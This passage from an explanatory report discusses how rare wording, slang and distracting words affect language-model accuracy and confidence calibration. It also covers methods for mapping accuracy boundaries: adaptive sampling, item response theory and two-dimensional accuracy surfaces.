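The size of the accuracy losses depends heavily on how the models had to answer. In the main test, each could write only one token, which is a severe limit for maths problems such as those in GSM8K. That benchmark accounts for nearly nine-tenths of Gemini's loss after the strongest insults. When the models could answer freely, Gemini's accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 77.7% after a random word, and four of the 35 comparisons across all the models were statistically significant. An irrelevant word such as "banana" also differs from slang that carries part of the question's meaning.

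Other studies suggest that a signal can work on familiar text and fail on unfamiliar text. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial text, then tested them on news and tweets. For one model, the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.92 to between 0.61 and 0.64. For a small language model, agreement between repeated answers was much better calibrated than token probability, but on the unfamiliar text its most unanimous answers were less reliable than their level of agreement implied.

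Training methods may contribute to the problem. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow instructions using languages with plenty of text. Confidence could then rise significantly even in languages with little text, while accuracy there improved slightly or not at all. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was consistently higher in languages with little training text than in those with plenty, by 6 to 19 points in four comparisons.

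Some evidence points the other way. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that a carefully calibrated measure stayed stable when the researchers paraphrased the text, but changed when they reordered the evidence. Xia and colleagues also found that most confidence scores barely changed when they reworded the instructions. But they kept the question itself fixed and changed phrases such as "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", which is a much smaller change than putting the question into slang.

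Wu and Xiao's results suggest that confidence can become useful again once a model has the missing information. They tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports a confidence score with each answer. Without a definition, the score's AUROC was 0.64 on both invented vocabulary and contracts. With a short explanation of the term, it rose to 0.82 on invented vocabulary and 0.87 on contracts. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so AUROC may have risen because the remaining errors were easier to detect.

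### Asking more questions near the boundary

A test with evenly spaced levels uses many questions where the result is obvious. In the worked example, the model gets 95% right at *r* = 0, so another 100 questions there would do little to locate the boundary. For a logistic curve, the information in one answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy at that level. This is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%, so one answer at 50% gives about as much information about where the curve lies as five at 95%.

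In adaptive sampling, the tester asks a few questions at widely spaced levels, fits a rough curve, and puts the next batch near the estimated boundary. The tester refits the curve after each batch and stops when the margin of error is small enough. A small open model, like the one Wu and Xiao used to predict errors, can help choose the first batch. Some questions should still go to the far ends of the range, because the curve may not have the expected shape.

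Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, automated a search of this kind. Their program combines a plain request with features that make it harder, such as length limits or a persuasive objection. It prefers questions that the model passes about half the time, and scores each one as:

reward = 1 − 2 × |pass rate − 0.5|

The program tends to add features if a question is too easy and to use fewer if it is too hard. Wang and colleagues didn't test rare words or slang, but a tester could run the same search with Latin terms, slang phrases or switches of language as the features.

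This method is poorly suited to finding confident errors, because a question that a model gets wrong every time has a pass rate of zero and earns no reward. The search therefore moves away from the repeated errors that confidence signals miss. To find these errors, a tester should save every question with a pass rate of zero and check whether a version in plainer language has a pass rate near 100%.

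Item response theory, which comes from research on human exams, puts questions and test-takers on one scale. In a common version, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability:

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^−*a*(θ − *b*))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the chance of guessing the right answer, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. If the slang version of a question has a higher *b* than the plain version, the difference is how much difficulty the slang adds.

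Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, estimated these values from the answers of more than 3,000 models. To test a new model, their program picks each question at random from the five that would reveal most about the model's ability, and updates its estimate after each answer. On HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test with 5,600 questions, it needed 41 questions to come within 0.157 on average of the ability estimated from the full set, on a scale where abilities ran from about −3 to 3.

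A new test of slang or legal terms can't start with adaptive testing, because nobody has yet estimated the difficulty of its questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) makes this point about new benchmarks in general. Wang and colleagues used only nine models to set their scale, which is more practical but makes the scale rougher. The first person to test a new kind of wording will probably have to use fixed levels, and can switch to adaptive testing once several models have answered the questions.

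### From a curve to a map

The worked example has one scale, but accuracy depends on the fact as well as the wording. Let *f* be the number of tenfold steps in how rarely people write about the fact, and suppose that log-odds = 3 − *r* − *f*. These invented accuracies then form a surface:

| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0 | 95% | 88% | 73% |
| *f* = 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
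| *f* = 2 | 73% | 50% | 27% |

The 80% boundary is now a line, *r* + *f* = 1.6. For a well-known fact (*f* = 0), accuracy stays at or above 80% with words up to about 40 times rarer than usual. For a fact ten times more obscure (*f* = 1), the limit drops to words about four times rarer. At *f* = 2, accuracy is below 80% even in plain wording, so *r* = 1.6 is the point of failure only for well-known facts.

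The choice between percentage points and log-odds can also change the conclusion. On this surface, one step in word rarity lowers accuracy by 7 points in the top row and 23 in the bottom row, though the effect on the log-odds is the same. In the earlier invented example, slang lowered accuracy by 6 points on common facts and 12 on rare ones, but the two losses are about equal in log-odds (0.54 and 0.49). A tester who wants to claim that slang is especially harmful for rare facts should report both measures.

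Mapping a surface takes many more questions than mapping a curve. Five levels on each of two scales make 25 combinations, or 2,500 questions at 100 each. Adaptive sampling reduces the number, but *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) found that choosing only the points closest to the current estimate of the boundary sampled the same places repeatedly and missed whole stretches of the boundary. On one measure, this strategy did worse than random sampling. Spreading the new points along the estimated boundary worked better. Engineers use similar methods to map the conditions in which a design fails, and *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation* (2025) describes one for tests that are resource-intensive or give noisy results.

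A single threshold cannot describe accuracy that falls and then recovers. With Shimgekar and colleagues' word groups ordered by toxicity, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 59.9% after polite words, 45.9% after random ones, and 59.6%, 56.3% and 46.9% after increasingly strong insults. If the lowest acceptable score were 55%, Gemini would pass, fail, pass twice and fail again. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so fitting one to these scores would give a single, misleading threshold. The problem here is ordering the groups by toxicity, because random words disrupt a question in some way other than by being rude.

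Qwen 72B scored higher on questions entirely in English or entirely in French than on code-switched questions, which were in English with French nouns, so its accuracy would dip in the middle of a scale from all English to all French. A tester who plots the raw score for each mixture before fitting a curve can see such a dip and report the range of mixtures where accuracy falls below the chosen threshold.

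Each model must be mapped separately, because a model that scores higher on plain questions can still reach its boundary sooner. Suppose a second model has log-odds of 4 − 2*r*. It scores 98% at *r* = 0, compared with 95% for the first model, and the two are equal at *r* = 1. At *r* = 2, the second model scores only 50%, compared with 73% for the first. Its accuracy falls below 80% at *r* = 1.3, compared with *r* = 1.6 for the first model.

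Real models also differ in this way. A random word lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 13 points and GPT-5-nano's by only 4. When 2023 models answered questions about Supreme Court cases, three made far fewer errors on the most prominent cases, but Llama 2 did not. Item response theory can hide such differences because it normally gives each question a single difficulty for all models. The confidence signals also need retesting. None of the ten methods that Xia and colleagues compared was best on every measure, and a cut-off chosen for one model may let through far more errors in the next version.
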